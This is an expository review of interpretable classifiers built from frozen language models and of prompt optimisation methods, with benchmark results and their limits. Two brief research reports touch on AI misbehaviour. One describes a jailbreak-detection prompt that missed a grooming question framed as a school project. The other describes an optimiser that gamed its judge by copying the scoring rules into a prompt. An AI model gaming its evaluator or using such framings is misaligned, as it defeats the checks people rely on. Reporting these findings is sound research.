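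Another hint helped GPT-4o fit the curve y = sin(x) + 2 from points with x between −3 and 3. Without the hint, it learned a straight line. With a note in the description that the data seemed to come from a periodic function, it learned a good approximation that also held outside the training range, where an ordinary neural network did much worse.

The same sentence worked less well with Llama-3, partly because the model calculated sines accurately only for x between about −2 and 2. Its mean squared error was 0.74 within the training range and 11.2 outside it, compared with 0.007 and 0.58 for the neural network. Giving Llama-3 a Python interpreter reduced both errors to about 0.00001, so the formula was correct but the frozen model could not evaluate it accurately on its own.

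The frozen model also fills in whatever a description omits. When Xiao and colleagues told Llama-3 only that the output was a constant plus a multiple of the input, it tended to multiply the input by about 1. When they gave ranges for the multiplier and the constant, it tended to use the midpoint of each. Rewording a complete description had less effect. Descriptions of y = 3.34x + 3.28 in plain prose, as a poem and in Literary Chinese all gave accurate predictions on average, although predictions from the poem and the Chinese version varied slightly more from run to run.

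### Chest X-rays

The X-ray task is the closest of these experiments to a practical use. GPT-4o learned to detect pneumonia from 100 images and then classified another 100, with each set split equally between pneumonia and normal. Its 74% accuracy is clearly better than guessing, but the margin of error is about nine percentage points because the test set is so small. The 48% accuracy for demonstrations is no better than guessing, so it is a weak baseline.

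Adding a sentence explaining that the image was an X-ray for identifying pneumonia raised accuracy and sped up training. The description learned without this sentence relied on general visual terms such as "visible opacities", while the one learned with it included "pneumatocele formation", the appearance of air-filled cysts in the lung. Xiao and colleagues suggest that medical professionals could validate such a description. A doctor could confirm that the listed features are signs of pneumonia, but would need tests on images to find out whether GPT-4o recognises them. Some of the vocabulary may come from GPT-4o's earlier training rather than from the 100 images.

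Conventional networks have reached higher accuracy on the full dataset, PneumoniaMNIST, which contains 5,856 chest X-rays of children, split into training, validation and test sets (*MedMNIST v2*, 2021). *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (2024) reports that ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, reached 83.1% accuracy on images of 28 × 28 pixels and 91.1% at 224 × 224. *MedMamba* (2024) lists 85.4% and 86.4% for ResNet-18 at these sizes, and 94.6% for Google's automated model-building service.

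These systems trained on thousands of images, not 100, and were tested on different images. The gap of 9 to 21 percentage points therefore does not measure how much using text in place of weights reduces accuracy. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a pretrained image network on the same 100 X-rays, since GPT-4o was also pretrained.

### Why one run is not enough

Best-of-five scores hide how much the runs differ. Xiao and colleagues repeated the two classification tasks with four other models, again without hints:

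| Model | Two blobs, five runs | Two circles, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100, 70, 100, 10, 95% | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100, 100, 100, 90, 100% | 100, 45, 100, 100, 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100, 100, 95, 100, 95% | 40, 35, 100, 50, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100, 100, 100, 45, 30% | 45, 35, 35, 85, 35% |

Runs failed in several ways. In polynomial regression, one Qwen run chose a straight line at the first step and spent the rest of training adjusting it, ending with a test error of 416. A DeepSeek run found a good quadratic at once, then replaced it with a more complicated function that fitted the training data but failed outside the range of that data. One linear regression run produced a formula with unspecified constants, which the learner could not evaluate. In a failed X-ray run, the optimiser described a two-layer neural network and how to train it, but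 not what pneumonia looks like, and it proposed adding more layers when this description performed badly.

More complex inputs were also a problem. With Llama-3, average accuracy on the blob task fell from 87% with two coordinates per point to 56% with ten, and the best of five runs fell from 100% to 70%. The model received the numbers as raw text, which may be a poor format for this kind of data. All the experiments used fewer than 200 training examples and fewer than 100 steps, so they do not show whether the method works at a larger scale.

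*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) repeated the method with the original prompts, Llama-3 70B and 100 training examples. Single runs on the two blobs scored 95%, 95% and 50%, an average of 80%. The paper also used a task in which the class depends on whether four integers have an even sum. Only four of fifteen runs classified every test example correctly, and most of the others did about as well as guessing. One scored 0%, which suggests that the model found the right distinction but reversed the labels.

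In another task, the correct rule was that the list contains a zero. One run instead learned a rule about two identical integers that are not adjacent, and scored 36.7%. The learned rule was clear, so someone who knew the subject might have spotted the mistake before using it, but anyone relying on the method to discover the rule would have needed test data to find it.

### Rejecting bad rewrites

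The original algorithm accepts every rewrite, so a bad rewrite can replace a good description. Zhang and colleagues add a test based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a probability distribution. The learner applies both the old and the new description to the current batch. Each correct answer multiplies a description's likelihood by 0.95, and each error multiplies it by 0.05. The learner always accepts the new description if its likelihood is at least as high as the old one's. Otherwise, the probability of accepting it is the new likelihood divided by the old, which is 1 in 19 for one extra error and 1 in 361 for two.

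This test would almost certainly have blocked the two-blob rewrite that raised the threshold to 9, because that rule makes at least two more errors on its own batch than the rule it replaced. It might not have blocked the earlier rewrite that introduced the threshold, because the new condition appeared to fit the optimiser's batch. Using more examples makes such a coincidental fit less likely.

Zhang and colleagues maintain ten descriptions at once and combine their predictions by vote. On the even-sum task, this gave 97.2% accuracy with the test and 75.0% when they accepted every rewrite. A second version, which weights each vote by the description's performance on the 40 most recent examples, scored 100% in all three repetitions. An unweighted majority vote over five independent runs of the original method averaged only 67.2%, because the wrong rules outnumbered the perfect ones, although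 there was always at least one perfect rule.

Both versions take about fifteen times as long as a single original run. A faster option is to run the original method several times and choose the best description on separate labelled examples, much as Šuppa and Kopčan do at the end of their prompt search. Zhang and colleagues report perfect scores for the best of five runs on the even-sum task, but they picked that run using the test data, so the scores somewhat overestimate what a developer would get.

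Their experiments cover only small synthetic tasks and one model from 2024, so the failure rates may be much lower with current models. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) adapts verbalized machine learning to longer, more complicated documents. It replaces the single free-form description with a rulebook in which a person can read each rule on its own.

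## Experiments that combine yes/no descriptions with numeric weights

A free-form description has to specify both what to look for in an input and how to combine the findings into a decision. In the two-blob run, the optimiser found the right feature immediately but then obscured it with badly chosen conditions. In a mixed design, a language model answers yes/no questions about the input, and a small logistic regression combines the answers using weights learned from labelled examples.

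The classifier has the form introduced earlier, logits = W · ⟦φ⟧(x). Zhong and colleagues give example weights of −5 for "is in English" and 3 for "is sports-related". In a two-class model with these weights and no bias, a sports report in another language would get a probability of 0.95, an English sports report 0.12, and an English text about anything else 0.007.

Finding good predicates is harder than finding W. Once the predicates are fixed, finding W takes only ordinary logistic regression on a table of ones and zeros.

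### Finding predicates by way of vectors

To make gradient descent possible, Zhong and colleagues temporarily replace each predicate with a vector. They first use a neural network to turn every text x into an *embedding* e_x, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for texts with similar content. The stand-in for a predicate is another vector of the same size, φ̃. The dot product φ̃ · e_x, which is larger when the two directions are closer, replaces the yes/no answer. This substitution is a *continuous relaxation*. The search then has four steps:

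1. Each vector starts as the embedding of a random text. The program alternately fits the weights and the vectors to the data.
2. For each vector, the program sorts a sample of texts by their dot products and shows the sorted list to a language model. The model suggests predicates that describe the high-scoring texts.
3. A second language model applies each suggestion to the texts. The program keeps the five suggestions whose answers correlate best with the dot products, and the best of them becomes the predicate.
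4. The program finds the least useful predicate, meaning the one whose removal increases the loss least. It optimises a new vector in its place, with the other predicates fixed, and repeats steps 2 and 3 to get five candidates. Whichever of the old predicate and the five candidates gives the lowest loss stays.

Step 4 runs ten times in the main experiments. The old predicate is compared with its possible replacements, so a bad suggestion cannot replace a good predicate, as it could in verbalized machine learning. The final classifier contains only the sentences and the weights, not the vectors.

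### Recovering known predicates

For their classification test, Zhong and colleagues built 20 classes from 5,000 newspaper articles, some of them translated. Three predicates define each class, for example "has a topic of sports", "is in Japan" and "is written in English". The method receives the articles with their class labels and has to find the predicates. In a clustering test, it receives no labels and has to find the topics in each of five text collections.

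The score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of the texts selected by the learned predicate that also satisfy the true one, and recall is the fraction of the texts satisfying the true predicate that the learned one selects. F1 is 1 when the two predicates select exactly the same texts.

| Method | Clustering, average F1 | Classification, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.27 | 0.51 |
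| Without refinement (no step 4) | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Without relaxation (random suggestions) | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.73 |

In plain prompting, the language model sees sample texts and proposes predicates until there are enough. Both parts of the full method, the vectors and the repeated replacement of weak predicates, improve the results, and on classification the replacement helps more. The quality of the embeddings also made little difference on classification. Embeddings that carry no information about which texts are similar gave an F1 of 0.72 on classification, but only 0.50 on clustering. K-means, a standard clustering method that produces no descriptions, scored 0.65 on the clustering test, so describing the clusters in words barely lowered the score.

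These scores measure how well the method recovered the predicates, not how many articles the classifier put in the right class. A look at individual predicates from DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, helps to interpret them:

| True topic | Learned topic | Texts with the true topic | Texts with the learned topic | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| athlete | sports | 7% | 7% | 0.98 |
| film | film | 6% | 7% | 0.91 |
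| animal | a specific species of plant or animal | 7% | 14% | 0.65 |
| plant | a specific species of plant or animal | 7% | 14% | 0.68 |
| artist | music | 7% | 12% | 0.37 |

The plant-or-animal predicate is accurate but too broad. If a predicate is true of every example in two equally sized classes and no others, its recall for either class is 1 and its precision is 0.5. This gives an F1 of 0.67, close to the values in the table. Plants and animals would both receive a 1 from this predicate, so a classifier could not separate them by changing its weight. It would need another predicate, such as "is about a plant".

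"Sports" and "athlete" have different meanings but select almost the same entries, because nearly all the sports entries in this collection are about athletes. In a collection that also covered stadiums and clubs, the two predicates would select different entries. Learned wording that matches almost perfectly on one dataset may therefore not work on another.

Zhong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write predicates, and newer models are probably better at it without help. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, planted 16 known features, such as years of experience and knowledge of Python, in 200 synthetic cover letters. They first gave GPT-5.4 all the letters at once and asked it directly for features, which tracked 13 of the 16. They then had a model compare letters in pairs and list the differences,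 and combined the comparisons with a statistical model that allowed for any tendency to favour a letter because of its position in the pair. This method tracked all 16 features and cost $3.45, compared with $0.26 for the direct request. When they spent about as much on scoring the directly requested features several times, the total was still 13, so GPT-5.4 had missed the other three because it didn't propose them.

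The letters received graded scores rather than yes/no answers, and success was measured differently, so 13 out of 16 is not directly comparable with the F1 scores above. Still, the result gives elaborate searches a stronger simple baseline.

### Adding descriptions where the classifier fails

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *Text Bottleneck Models*, in which a linear layer predicts a text's label using only a language model's answers to a short list of questions. The list starts empty. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-4 proposes a new question based on examples that the current classifier gets wrong, and the question stays on the list if it improves the score by a set margin.

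For instance, a three-star and a five-star restaurant review may both praise the food and the atmosphere, so a classifier that asks only about those cannot tell the reviews apart. If the three-star review complains about a limited menu, adding a question about menu variety would distinguish them. Each answer counts as +1, −1 or 0, with 0 for texts that are unclear or do not mention the subject.

On three sentiment classification tasks, Text Bottleneck Models averaged 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4 with up to ten demonstrations. On six other tasks, they averaged 74.5%, compared with 82.3% for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and 76.5% for GPT-4. Most of the tests used 250 training and 250 test examples, so small differences mean little, but the gap on fake news was large, with 75.5% for Text Bottleneck Models and 95.0% for the fine-tuned model. Ludan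 and colleagues suggest that some tasks do not split well into separate questions. Whether a claim is true can depend on when someone made it, and a weighted sum cannot represent that dependence unless one of the questions already combines the claim and its timing.

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) uses a similar loop with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model writes ten yes/no feature definitions and applies them to the texts, and a logistic regression learns the weights. The model then receives the most common confusions, how often each feature is true in each class, and how accuracy changes when each feature is absent. It keeps the strongest features and rewrites the others. A new set replaces the old one only if it scores better in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests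 on the rest.

| Test accuracy (%) | Word counts | Initial definitions | Evolved definitions | Model classifies directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| GoEmotions (seven emotions) | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| HELOC (credit risk) | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |
| Average | 57.9 | 60.9 | 63.8 | 59.7 |

Evolving the definitions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on average. Each of the three test splits had only 100 examples. At 70% accuracy, the standard error for one split is about 4.6 points, so the gain is promising but not firmly established. On AG News, the evolved definitions did slightly worse than the initial ones, and both did much worse than the same model answering directly. The news categories are already clear from their names, and reducing an article to ten yes/no answers discards useful information.

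The credit-risk result shows how a model can fail on an unfamiliar kind of input, in this case a list of each applicant's financial figures written out as text. When the model classified applicants directly, with no labelled examples, it labelled 81% of a balanced test set as at risk and was right about half the time. Even a logistic regression on word counts, trained on labelled data, did much better. Most of the improvement over direct classification therefore came from using labelled data, and only 3.7 points came from evolving the definitions.

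Many of the evolved credit features are numerical thresholds, such as "Net Fraction Of Revolving Burden > 40". Ordinary code can check these exactly, without a language model. Butler and colleagues did not include the natural alternative for this task, a conventional classifier trained on the original numbers.

### What a reader can learn from the weights

With ten features, a person can trace a decision through the definitions, the answers and the weights. In a two-class logistic regression, a yes answer with weight w multiplies the odds by exp(w). The largest weight in the credit model has a magnitude of 0.652, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.9. The smallest, 0.050, changes them by about 5%, so a developer could probably remove that feature with little effect.

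The descriptions can also reveal which features of the text predict a dataset's labels. Ludan and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task that should require reading both. Some of the questions it learned concerned only one sentence, which matches a known flaw in that dataset. Zhong and colleagues fitted three predicates to users' choices between answers from two 2024 chatbots, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus. Users tended to prefer Llama for open-ended questions and Claude for technical ones, and the maintainers of the comparison site had reached the same conclusion by hand.

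Redundant predicates make the weights harder to interpret. If two predicates give the same answer for every text, weights of 1 and 1 produce the same predictions as weights of 2 and 0, so neither weight alone shows how much their shared content matters. When Ludan and colleagues inspected their models' questions on six datasets, they judged 25% redundant. Another 15% had *leakage*, meaning the question effectively asks for the final label. A sarcasm classifier that relies on the question "is the tone sarcastic?" has a readable feature, but the feature doesn't explain the prediction because the language model still makes the whole judgement.

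Features are less redundant when they are written after looking at data. Arnaudo and colleagues tested their method on online debates, predicting which of two replies had changed someone's mind. They also had GPT-5.4 propose 16 features from a description of the task alone, and these were so correlated that they amounted to about four independent features. Sixteen features derived from the pairwise comparisons amounted to six to eight independent ones.

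A logistic regression on those 16 features was right on about 62% of test pairs, about the same as one on 3,072 embedding values. A model that directly picked the more persuasive reply was right on 57%. However, a very simple rule based only on reply length was right on 59%, so the readable features improved on it by only about three points.

### Reducing the number of model calls

The language model has to check every candidate predicate against every training text. To group 1,024 chatbot conversations by purpose, Zhong and colleagues tried around 100 predicates, which required about 100,000 model calls. Text Bottleneck Models also need more calls for each new input as the list of questions grows. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) cites these calls as the reason tests of Text Bottleneck Models covered so few texts.

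Butler and colleagues reduce the number of model calls by asking for all ten answers in one reply. Ten rounds of training on 500 texts take 5,010 calls, but classifying a new text takes one, the same as asking the model for the label. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) replaces the yes/no answers with a measure of similarity between the text and each concept, much as Zhong and colleagues do during their search. This takes less computation, but a text can be similar to a description without satisfying it.

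A language model can also help design a classifier without answering any questions about the inputs. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), Uddin, Farazi and colleagues had Claude write programs around RoBERTa-large, a frozen *encoder* (a model that turns text into vectors). Each program places the input in several templates, such as the text followed by "It was" and a blank, and collects the encoder's internal values. Standard formulas then calculate the classifier's weights from labelled examples, without gradient descent.

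On 11 datasets used during development, the method averaged 0.3 to 0.6 points more than full fine-tuning and LoRA with 512 to 8,192 labelled training examples. With only 16 examples per class, its lead over full fine-tuning grew to 5.3 points. These results somewhat favour the method because the same datasets shaped its design. On six held-out datasets, it was about level with full fine-tuning. It scored 0.5 points below prompt-based fine-tuning with 512 labelled examples and 1.3 points below with 8,192. Prompt-based fine-tuning adjusts the encoder's weights while presenting inputs through a template.

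The final design runs the encoder 17 times per input, although an encoder is far smaller than the language models that answer predicates. Uddin and colleagues did not compare Claude's templates with human-written ones, and they do not claim that having a language model write them improved accuracy. The final design also lacks the readability of the mixed design. A person can read the templates, but they do not state the classifier's rule, which draws on 216 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

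### Whether a person would give the same answers

In a post explaining the method, Zhong defines a predicate's denotation as the answers a person would give, and uses a language model in place of the person to save labour. If the model's answers differ from a person's, the weights are still correct for the model's answers, but a reader will misunderstand what the weights apply to. Butler and colleagues therefore recommend checking the model's answers about the features separately from the accuracy of the final label.

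The size of the problem depends on the subject. Ludan and colleagues asked crowd workers to answer the same questions as GPT-4. On the median question, GPT-4 agreed with them 89% of the time for restaurant reviews but only 55% of the time for fake news. One fake-news question was about fact-checking, and GPT-4 answered it without access to outside sources. The weak agreement may also help explain the poor accuracy on the fake-news task.

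Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, make agreement a condition for using a feature at all. One model applies the definition to the texts, and a different model applies it independently. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters for rare features. Two raters who each say yes to a random 10% of texts agree 82% of the time, but their κ is 0. Wang and colleagues reject any definition with a κ below 0.70. If a feature is true of half the texts and each model independently mislabels a fraction η of them, then κ = (1 − 2η)², so a κ of 0.70 corresponds to an error rate of about 8%.

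Their method also discourages leakage by showing the model pairs of similar texts with different labels, which directs attention to specific differences, and by accepting a new feature only if it improves on the existing ones. Across ten tasks, the resulting classifiers predicted about as well as Text Bottleneck Models. In an audit with 232 human raters, people agreed more with each other and with the models about these features, and judged them less likely to restate the label.

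However, the errors of two language models may not be independent, since the models learn from overlapping data. In a science and technology news task, κ between the two models was about 0.36 higher than κ between people for features that required reading comprehension. Two models can thus agree on an interpretation that people don't share, so a developer who wants to know how people understand a definition has to ask people.

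Wang and colleagues avoid this problem for some features by writing them as regular expressions, exact patterns that a program searches for. A pattern for "contains a final game score" gives every user the same answer. But a pattern matches only wording, which is not enough for a feature such as "asks for a refund".

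## Benchmark tests of rules learned from classification errors

Text Bottleneck Models use a classifier's mistakes to find new questions, then combine the answers with numeric weights. Error-driven prompt optimisation instead writes the whole correction as a rule in the prompt for the frozen model to apply. Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *From Errors to Rules* on eight public classification datasets with 2 to 150 classes.

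### From a batch of mistakes to a rule

Their method, Error-Guided Optimization (ERGO), starts with a minimal prompt that lists the labels and asks for exactly one of them. It shuffles up to 200 labelled training examples into batches of 20 and works through the batches in turn:

1. The frozen model classifies the batch with the current prompt.
2. A language model receives the right answers and the wrong ones, with the correct label for each mistake.
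3. It names the pairs of labels that the classifier confuses, writes rules to tell them apart, and rewrites the whole prompt, including the instruction, the demonstrations and the guidelines.
4. A program scores the new prompt on about 100 separate validation examples.

The next batch starts from the new prompt even if its score is lower. At the end, ERGO returns the version with the best validation score. This avoids the problem in the two-blob run, where a bad late rewrite replaced a good early one. The right answers are included to keep rules from becoming too broad, since a rule that fixes three mistakes can break ten cases the prompt already handled.

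*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, ERGO's forerunner. In each round, ProTeGi uses textual gradients, the written criticisms described earlier, to produce many edited prompts. A language model also paraphrases these prompts, and the four most promising candidates go on to the next round. On four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on engineers' quickly written prompts by 15.3% on average. Test scores peaked after about three rounds, which Pryzant and colleagues consider a possible sign of overfitting.

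Their examples also include a harmful edit to a prompt for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to make an AI system break its own rules. With the original prompt, the classifier missed a message that asked about child grooming techniques "for my school project". The edit changed the question to whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task.

Cui and colleagues compared the two methods on the same test data. ERGO averaged 84.7%, while ProTeGi averaged 83.5% with 7.7 times as many model calls.

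### How one question about a company produced a rule

The TREC dataset sorts questions into six classes by the kind of answer they need: human beings, entities, descriptions, locations, numeric values and abbreviations. Its annotators put questions about companies, armies, political parties and other organisations under "human beings", so that is the correct label for "What party was Winston Churchill a member of?" Nobody could work out this convention from the label's name. With only the minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 71.9% of test questions correctly.

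In one run, the third batch included the question "What Japanese electronics company was named for a coastal city?", which the model had misclassified as "entities". The diagnosis was that the classifier treated companies as entities instead of human organisations. The new rule assigned questions of the form "What [company/organization/band/team]" to "human beings". Cui and colleagues report that this rule corrects the classification of more than 25 of the 451 test questions.

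Over five runs, ERGO averaged 90.0% on TREC. GEPA, an evolutionary search that also rewrites prompts in response to errors, averaged 85.3%. GEPA's version of the rule was narrower. It covered questions about organisations that had done something, but not questions that ask which organisation fits a description.

A prompt with 20 varied training examples was nearly as accurate as ERGO, scoring 89.3% without stating the convention. ERGO was more accurate on "human beings" (95.4% against 89.9%) but less accurate on locations (82.2% against 85.5%) and abbreviations (86.7% against 91.1%). The written rule's clearest advantage here is that a person can read it and decide whether to keep it.

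The result also depends on the model. When Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, both classified the questions and rewrote the prompt, its accuracy on TREC stayed at about 41%. Mistral Large 3 improved only from 58.6% to 60.0%.

### Results on eight datasets

The table gives average test accuracy over five runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The demonstrations are 20 training examples chosen to differ from one another. DSPy, a widely used framework, is tested with an optimiser that searches over combinations of instructions and demonstrations. The last column is the share of the demonstration prompt's errors that fall in its three most confused label pairs.

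| Dataset (classes) | Varied demonstrations | DSPy | GEPA | ERGO | Errors in top three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, question types (6) | 89.3 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 90.0 | 60.7% |
| CLINC150, user requests (150) | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 22.3% |
| RTE, whether one text implies another (2) | 91.3 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 100% |
| Ethos, hate speech (2) | 85.4 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 88.1 | 100% |
| Yahoo Answers, topics (10) | 72.7 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 16.8% |
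| 20 Newsgroups, topics (20) | 70.8 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 16.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews (2) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.8 | 100% |
| MASSIVE, voice commands (60) | 89.2 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 17.9% |
| Average | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.6 | |

The four averages do not differ significantly. The demonstrations needed no search, whereas ERGO used about 1,050 model calls per run and around ten times as many labelled examples.

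ERGO raised average accuracy by 5.3 points over its own starting prompt. All of that came from TREC and Ethos, with gains of about 18 and 24 points, because the gains and losses on the other six datasets cancel out. On Yahoo Answers, 20 Newsgroups and MASSIVE, the optimised prompts did 0.6 to 1.7 points worse than the starting prompt. ERGO could have kept the starting prompt in those cases, so the rewrites must have scored higher in validation even though they did not help on new inputs.

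### When rules beat examples

Cui and colleagues argue that rules help when errors are concentrated in a few pairs of easily confused labels, because one sentence can then correct many of them. TREC fits this account well. CLINC150 fits it less directly, since its errors are spread over many rare pairs, but several of those pairs involve the same distinction. ERGO learned from one misclassified request that creating or changing something takes the "update" label and looking something up takes the plain one. For example, setting up a reminder belongs to "reminder_update", while asking about existing reminders belongs to "reminder", and the calendar labels work the same way. Twenty demonstrations cover only 13% of the 150 labels, so they rarely include both labels in an easily confused pair.

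On Ethos, the first rewrite stated that hate speech must both target people for their identity and dehumanise or threaten them. This helped the classifier stop flagging comments that were merely profane or violent. The rule covers all such comments, whereas a demonstration could have shown only that one of them was not hate speech. However, the rule also led the classifier to miss gendered slurs that GEPA's broader definition caught.

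Examples work better than rules when there are many overlapping classes and no single distinction explains the errors. On 20 Newsgroups, ERGO saw 20 messages at a time and wrote rules about keywords that also appeared in messages from other groups. GEPA's advice to look beyond keywords worked somewhat better, and varied demonstrations worked best. On MASSIVE, 20 randomly chosen demonstrations scored 90.1%, more than any method in the table.

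This account is less successful at predicting new results. The share of errors in the top three pairs is uninformative for a two-class task, where only two confusions are possible and the share is always 100%. On six further datasets not used to develop the account, ERGO was never the most accurate method. Varied demonstrations were best on four and DSPy on two. The account correctly predicted that rules would not give an advantage on datasets with widely scattered errors, but ERGO also failed to come first on the three datasets with concentrated errors. Cui and colleagues attribute two of those cases to label names that already made the distinctions obvious, leaving no hidden convention to learn.

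So someone has to read the errors to judge whether a rule is likely to help. Cui and colleagues recommend trying demonstrations first, then looking for a distinction that recurs in the mistakes. Their ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, supports this order. When ERGO could rewrite only the demonstrations, average accuracy was slightly higher than with full rewriting, but accuracy on TREC fell by 5.5 points.

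### Lucky prompts in classification searches

In 35% of runs in the same experiments, DSPy found nothing better than the default instruction it started with. It scored candidates on samples of 35 examples, and these scores exceeded test accuracy by up to 14 points.

Luck alone can produce a gap nearly this large. If a search tries 20 prompts that are all exactly 85% accurate and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 95% on average on 35 examples. Real prompts tend to fail on the same examples, which reduces the effect, but a search may try many more than 20. The generalisation bounds described earlier similarly allow for the number of prompts a search could return.

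Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found the same problem in a legal task, deciding whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. With GPT-4o-mini as the classifier, optimisation raised validation accuracy by 12 points but lowered test accuracy by 2. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised validation accuracy by 20 points and test accuracy by 2. The validation set had only 25 examples, so the validation gains amount to three and five more correct answers.

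The small changes in test accuracy also hid many changes in individual answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the new prompt corrected 8 of the 49 test answers and made 9 correct answers wrong. The number of correct answers fell by only one, although about a third of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gives another example, from a task of judging whether evidence supports a claim. Two prompts each scored 66.7% on 24 development examples, but their accuracy differed by 8.3 percentage points on 120 held-out examples.

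More elaborate search does not necessarily help either. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) removed the training from a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write better prompts. The model instead proposed prompts from randomly chosen examples, and the program kept the best. On two groups of classification tasks, this simpler version scored 77.1% and 57.2% at about a third of the cost of the full method, which scored 76.7% and 57.6%. The training raised scores by about two points on general-knowledge questions and on tasks that required generated text.

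One of ERGO's competitors was a similarly simple method that picked the best of five proposed instructions. It averaged 82.2%, significantly less than ERGO, and almost all of that difference comes from Ethos, where it scored 63.4%. Learning from errors therefore helped a lot on Ethos but made little difference on average across the other seven datasets, where this method averaged 84.9% and ERGO 85.2%.

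### Null results on other kinds of task

The best-known negative result comes from rating, chat and summarisation tasks rather than classification. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisation methods on four such tasks with Claude Haiku, running each method three times per task. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt did worse than the unoptimised one. Yet all six methods improved performance on one of the tasks, by up to 6.8 points, because it rewarded an output format that the model could produce but did not use by default. TREC is similar, since Claude could already recognise a question about a company and only needed to know which label to give it.

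*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested four families of optimisers on recent reasoning models, mostly on extracting information, analysing financial data and solving problems. None produced a statistically significant gain with qwen3.8-flash, the main model. On 190 difficult science questions, GEPA proposed rewrites for 28 rounds and accepted none. Yang and Li conclude that a prompt can correct misunderstandings about format and instructions but cannot supply missing knowledge or overcome a limit on answer length. But many of their searches used only 5 development and 8 validation examples, so some of the failures may reflect a lack of data.

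Yang and Li also found an exception on the financial task, where GEPA raised gpt-6's score by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. About a quarter of this gain came from a section of the prompt that reproduced the scoring program's own rules, which GEPA had inferred from feedback. They call this gaming the judge. In classification, reconstructing the rules behind the labels is often the purpose of the search, if the labels reflect what the developer wants.

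Prompt search can also fail because different inputs need different prompts. Suppose prompt A answers 80% of one half of the questions correctly and 40% of the other half, while prompt B does the reverse. Both average 60%, so their scores give no basis for choosing between them. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of cancellation on competition mathematics. Training on 30 questions brought no improvement, but training on two questions whose results depended strongly on the prompt did, and the improvement extended to other mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary search worked on an instruction-following task, where a good prompt tended to help with most inputs. The same cancellation may occur on 20 Newsgroups, where a keyword rule can help classify one group's messages but cause errors on another's.

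Small samples sometimes cause trouble outside classification too. *MAGE* (2026) reports that prompts optimised by GEPA on 30 training examples scored 34.0%, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a search guided by only 24 validation tasks raised the average reward from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-out tasks with new topics. Part of the validation gain disappeared on the new tasks, but there were enough of them to confirm that the improvement was real.

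### Which edits help

Optimisation can improve a prompt even if the prompt learns nothing from the correct answers. Melcer and colleagues deliberately gave their optimisers wrong answers as feedback on three reasoning datasets, and found that the resulting prompts were not significantly less accurate. They think most of the improvement came from general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid answering "unknown". The TREC rule must have come from the correct labels, because wrong labels could not have shown which class the annotators put companies in.

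Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked at individual edits. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy searches on reasoning benchmarks. For each kind of edit, they compared the change in accuracy with and without it, and weighted the pairs to adjust for differences in the earlier prompts, such as length and number of demonstrations. Four associations remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons:

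| Edit | Kind of task | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant material | Step-by-step symbol tasks | −6.0 points |
| More encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Step-by-step symbol tasks | +6.2 points |
| Added reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic word problems | −10.3 points |
| Added requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

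These figures do not show that the edits caused the changes. Optimisers often make several edits at once, and they may add reminders when a prompt is already performing badly. The arithmetic result also comes largely from one dataset. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model can learn an annotation convention, so the negative result for "do not" is not a reason to leave exceptions out of a class definition.

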